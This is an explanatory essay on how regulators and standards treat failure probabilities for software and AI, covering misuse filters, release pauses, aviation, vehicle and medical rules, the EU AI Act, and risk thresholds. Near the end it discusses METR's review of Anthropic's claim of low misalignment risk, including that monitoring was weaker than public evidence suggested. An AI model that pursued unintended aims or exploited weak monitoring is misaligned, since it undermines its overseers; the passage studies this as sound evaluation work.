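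The cost comparison is little help here because it depends on differences in failure rate that no test could detect. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 billion, and the filter costs half a cent per answer, as in the first example. If an answer has a one-in-10^14 chance of enabling the attack, the expected loss is a hundredth of a cent and the filter isn't worth it. If the chance is one in 10^11, the expected loss is ten cents and the filter is well worth its cost.

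### Restricting access or waiting

A developer can still get a hard guarantee against dangerous advice if it accepts that the model will give fewer useful answers. For example, it could refuse every question about pathogens, provided it can define the subject broadly enough for a program to enforce the rule. Biologists would then lose help with legitimate work. A less drastic option is to give detailed answers only to people whose identity and job the developer has checked.

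Suppose vetting people who ask about restricted subjects turns away 98% of attackers and 40% of legitimate users. If the remaining attackers behave as before, the harm falls fifty-fold. Turning away that many legitimate users may be acceptable because most people never ask about these subjects. If the subjects account for one legitimate request in 1,000, the developer loses 40% of those requests but only 0.04% of legitimate use overall. Vetting still isn't a hard guarantee, since an attacker could steal a scientist's account or be a scientist. It also relies on a classifier to recognise requests about the restricted subjects, and the classifier can miss some.

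Developers can also delay a release until their filters improve. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones). According to the passage Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring.

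The release pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced in the same essay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay applies to training the next generation of models, to improve alignment and protect the models from theft. The release pause has no fixed length and depends on the quality of the filters.

Waiting to release a new model is like using a filter that blocks all of its outputs, so b is 100%. People can still use the older models, so V is only the extra value of the new one. On the simple comparison, a developer should wait only if the expected harm per output exceeds all of that extra value. This test is much stricter than the one for a filter that blocks 5% of outputs. A developer could reasonably wait even when the averages don't meet it, because it can still release the model later but can't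 reverse a terrible loss.

The benefit of waiting also depends on other companies, because one company's pause prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company can influence its competitors by showing that responsible practices are possible, and he wants legislation that would slow the whole industry.

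Amodei also writes that people can never reduce risks to "precisely zero" but can make them very small. Anthropic therefore has to decide what miss rate is low enough for its misuse classifiers. Amodei doesn't give one in the passage about the pause. A useful standard would state the miss rate, the attackers it applies to and how many attempts they get, so that when the pause ends, outsiders could judge whether the classifiers meet it.

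## How regulators and standards treat probabilities

Engineers in different industries disagree about whether software can have a failure rate. IEC 61508, the industrial standard behind the safety integrity levels described earlier, recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at the highest level. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, also sorts software into levels, but a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". An aircraft maker therefore can't convert a program's level into a failure rate and add it to those of the pumps and valves. DO-178C also gives no guidance on methods that predict software's reliability from its development process, because those available when it was written "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

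In practice the two standards are closer than this suggests, because under both, assessors mostly look at how developers built the software. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for each safety function but doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets its share of that target. Developers follow a list of recommended methods, and the annex with the statistical tables is only guidance. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which a developer adequately demonstrated the software's reliability, though they think this should be routine.

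### Can a program have a failure rate?

Daniels and Tudor argue that failure rates make sense for metal parts, which corrode, wear out and vary in manufacture, but not for software, which does none of these things. The usual formulas assume that each run of a program fails independently and with the same probability. Suppose a program adds one to a counter on each run, and the counter can't go above 65,535. The program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Just before that failure, the rule of three would give a failure rate below about 0.005%, with 95% confidence.

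Bugs also cluster, which the simple formulas don't account for. In one library of numerical software, about 80% of the components had no known bugs, so finding one bug in a component is a reason to expect more there. Daniels and Tudor add that an attacker could hide harmful code behind a rare trigger, like the keystrokes that opened a flight simulator in Excel 97.

Ladkin and Littlewood accept that a program always fails, or never fails, when exactly the same circumstances recur. In their account, the uncertainty is about which input comes next. Let P(d) be the probability that the next input is d, and let F(d) be 1 if the program gives a wrong output for d and 0 if it gives a right one. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

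the sum of P(d) × F(d) over all possible inputs d.

A failure rate, like a compliance rate, therefore depends on both the program and the inputs it receives. Besides a constant mix of inputs and complete failure records, the coin-toss formulas require each run to be independent of earlier runs.

The counter program breaks this condition, so its clean record would not count. A nuclear plant's shutdown system may meet it, because such systems often return to the same starting state after each use. It can even have some memory. If it reacts to how fast a temperature is rising, for example, engineers can treat the series of readings as one input. Daniels and Tudor agree that the assumptions might hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs.

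The dispute is therefore mainly about how much real software qualifies, and Ladkin and Littlewood give reasons to doubt that much does. They imagine a client who offers 100 million failure-free hours of an operating system as evidence for SIL 3. An operating system keeps information from the moment it starts until it shuts down, so everything it receives in between has to count as a single input. Hardly any such input will ever occur twice, and to them it "remains a mystery" how anyone could show that future use will match the record. They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

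A chatbot fits these conditions better than an operating system does. If each conversation starts afresh with the same model and settings, one conversation can count as one demand, and the model's random choices can count as part of the input. An agent that keeps notes between tasks is more like the operating system. In both cases, recording every failure is hard when people need judgement to recognise a violation.

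Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on careful development and, where practicable, formal proof. (Tudor's company makes a tool for this.) They point out that in nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178C and its predecessor, DO-178B, nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to meet its requirements. This is itself a statistical argument, but about a way of developing software rather than any one program. It leaves out cases in which the requirements were wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified.

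Neural networks have no such record. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this partly by restricting their use. Its proposal on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, limits how critical a function an AI component may perform and restricts learning in service. Limiting how critical the function is reduces the harm from errors that nobody has ruled out. Restricting learning keeps test results relevant, because a component that keeps learning soon differs from the one engineers tested.

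### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles, as Gardner reports in *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). The forum adopted two texts because countries cooperate on vehicle rules under two treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The other, numbered 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

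Regulation No. 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft in a notice dated 30 July 2026, and it becomes law unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

Both texts rely on a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer must show that its vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicles and reporting incidents after they go on sale.

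Neither phrase comes with a number. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the January 2026 draft of the global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum, quotes minutes that explain the choice. In March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that both texts depend more on the safety case, the company's safety management and later monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

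One requirement in the January draft does sound absolute: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Nobody could prove this for a car on public roads, where the software has to interpret rain, glare and the intentions of cyclists. The requirement is workable because the safety case allows some remaining risk, as long as that risk isn't unreasonable.

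Manufacturers can compare a vehicle with a careful driver in at least two ways. They can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, or work out what an attentive driver would do in a particular emergency and test whether the vehicle does as well. The choice can decide whether the vehicle passes. If human drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles, but those who are sober and paying attention have two, then a robotaxi with three is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one. The second method avoids this problem but covers only the emergencies that somebody thought to test.

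Wording proposed for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose their method. They would have to explain it, but no method would count as better than the others. The guidance isn't final, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The engineering association SAE has also suggested wording on unreasonable risk. Under SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a weakness in the system would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one. Manufacturers would therefore have to consider probabilities, but they would still have no limit to compare them with.

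The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objected that a comparison with an imaginary driver is "insufficient without objective evaluation criteria". It also wants an independent assessment of each safety case, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and would otherwise be the only judges of their own arguments. It asks manufacturers to report how many miles their systems drive. Without that figure, ten crashes in a million miles look the same in a list of incidents as ten in 100 million, a rate one hundred times lower.

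Countries can add their own numbers to the global draft. China's representative described a national regulation that builds on it with more detailed provisions, according to the minutes in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). A country that can't incorporate a global regulation only has to give notice and a reason, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, which by law must be specific and objective.

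### A number in a European footnote

The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles, written four years earlier, do contain numbers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk to passengers and other road users that is higher than with a human driver in comparable situations. A footnote in the original text suggests an indicative limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation for vehicles entering the market. A manufacturer can use another measure if it can show that the measure leads to the same absence of unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended the regulation.

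Test driving can't confirm such a rate before a vehicle goes on sale. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand test vehicles driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years to drive that many hours, and the software would change many times in that time. The rate is more useful as a design target, which the manufacturer can divide among components and support with simulations.

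Because the definition refers to "overall" risk, a vehicle could also satisfy it while putting some people in more danger than a human driver would. For example, it might prevent ten deaths among its passengers but cause five more among cyclists. The regulation partly guards against this with a separate rule that the system must not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside it.

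The regulation also has limits that a tester can check directly. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. If another car cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the speed at which the gap is closing, β is the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds the system has to react, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. When v is 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the result is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

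The policy is precise, but a vehicle that passes 100 test runs could still fail in up to about 3% of such encounters, even if the runs were a fair sample.

### Confidence intervals in medicine

Regulators can ask for better statistics when developers can collect many cases with known answers. A developer of tumour-detection software, for instance, can test it on scans from patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to report how uncertain their performance figures are, for example with confidence intervals.

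The interval matters because the same percentage can be strong or weak evidence. If the software finds 95 of 100 tumours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. If it finds 950 of 1,000, the interval runs from about 93% to 96%. A regulator that wants at least 90% of tumours found could accept the second result but not the first.

The interval doesn't apply to scans unlike those in the sample, such as scans from older machines, so developers also need results for different patient groups and kinds of equipment.

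This approach suits a program with a narrow task better than one that writes free text. ISO/TS 24971-2:2026, an international guide to managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices, excludes language models, so a company whose model summarises patients' notes can't simply follow it. The company would also have to decide what counts as an error, including omissions such as a missed allergy.

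### "Acceptable" risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many more uses of AI than the rules for cars and medical devices, so it would be hard to write a single failure rate into it. Its strictest duties for AI systems on the market apply to *high-risk* ones, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce the risks until what remains, both for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no numerical limit.

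Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Suppose a company sells software that rejects unsuitable job applications. Before testing, it might decide that the software may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. If the tests show 4%, the company can't then raise the limit to 5%, but this requirement doesn't stop it from choosing 5% at the start.

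Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Buyers can use these figures to compare products if the providers measured the same thing. For a hiring tool, an accuracy of 95% might cover all applicants or only those with a conventional career.

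The rules for the most capable general-purpose models give companies even more discretion. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of large-scale harms and compare the result with their own criteria for accepting a risk. The estimates may be numerical or qualitative, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for severity.

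Words such as "unlikely" can hide large disagreements. If one company uses the word for a chance of one in ten and another uses it for one in 10,000, then for an accident that would kill 10,000 people, the first company expects 1,000 deaths and the second expects one. Asking for a number would expose the difference, but either estimate could still be wrong, and a guess of 0.01% can look like a measurement.

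### Setting a limit on risk itself

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI companies should commit to numerical limits on risk. Companies more often use *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. A *risk threshold* states how much risk is too much. For example, a company could promise to limit how many percentage points its model adds to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

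A risk threshold is better in principle than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm people want to avoid. A capability matters only because of what someone might do with it, and the same capability can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. A risk threshold also lets people compare AI with other industries and argue openly about how much risk society should accept.

These probabilities are hard to estimate. To calculate the chance of a major cyberattack, a company would need to know how many criminals might try, how much the model would help them, and how often existing defences would stop them. Suppose its best estimate is 0.01%, but each of these three factors could be ten times too high or too low. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 0.00001% or as high as 10%, so the company could not reliably tell whether the risk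 was below a threshold of 0.1%.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This keeps the uncertain risk calculation out of day-to-day decisions, but the capability thresholds still partly depend on it. If a company misjudges how much harm a capability could cause, it will set the capability threshold in the wrong place, and a model below that threshold could still be too dangerous. They also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that risk thresholds should play a more direct role if risk estimates become reliable.

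### How an outsider reviewed a claim of low risk

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, agreed with this conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence weak.

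METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Working safeguards may keep the risk low as models improve, but limited ability becomes a weaker reason with every improvement, so somebody has to make the case again for the next model.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is good evidence only if the methods would have yielded a different result had the risk been high. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods yield a finding of low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also yield that finding 80% of the time when the risk is high, the finding lowers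 the reader's estimate only to 8.6%. If they do so only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 1.2%.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. The results of the independent safety case assessments that Consumer Reports requested would also depend on how much the assessor is allowed to see.

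### What each regime accepts

The rules differ in the evidence they ask for and in who decides how much risk is acceptable:

| Rules | Main evidence | Numbers | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Recommended development methods, sometimes with operating history | Target failure rates for safety functions | The standard defines the levels |
| DO-178C | Proof that developers met the objectives for the software's level | No failure rate for software | Not expressed as a rate |
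| UN driverless-vehicle rules | Safety case, audits, tests and monitoring | No quantitative performance requirements in the January 2026 draft | The manufacturer argues for it and authorities assess it |
| EU driverless-vehicle rules (2022 text) | Safety documents, audits and scenario tests | Limits for some scenarios, and an indicative 10^-7 deaths per hour | The manufacturer, with the indicative figure as a guide |
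| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management and tests | Thresholds chosen before testing | Mostly the provider |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk estimates and model evaluations | Optional | The company that signs |
| FDA draft guidance | Performance studies on patient data | Results with their uncertainty | The FDA, when it reviews the device |

Regulators rely most on statistical evidence where developers can collect many cases with known answers, as in medicine. For very rare or poorly understood harms, they rely more on how a company works and whether its argument is coherent. In several of these regimes, the company also sets the risk limit it has to meet. Reviewers therefore have to judge the limit as well as the evidence, since a company can prove that it meets a limit that is far too lenient.
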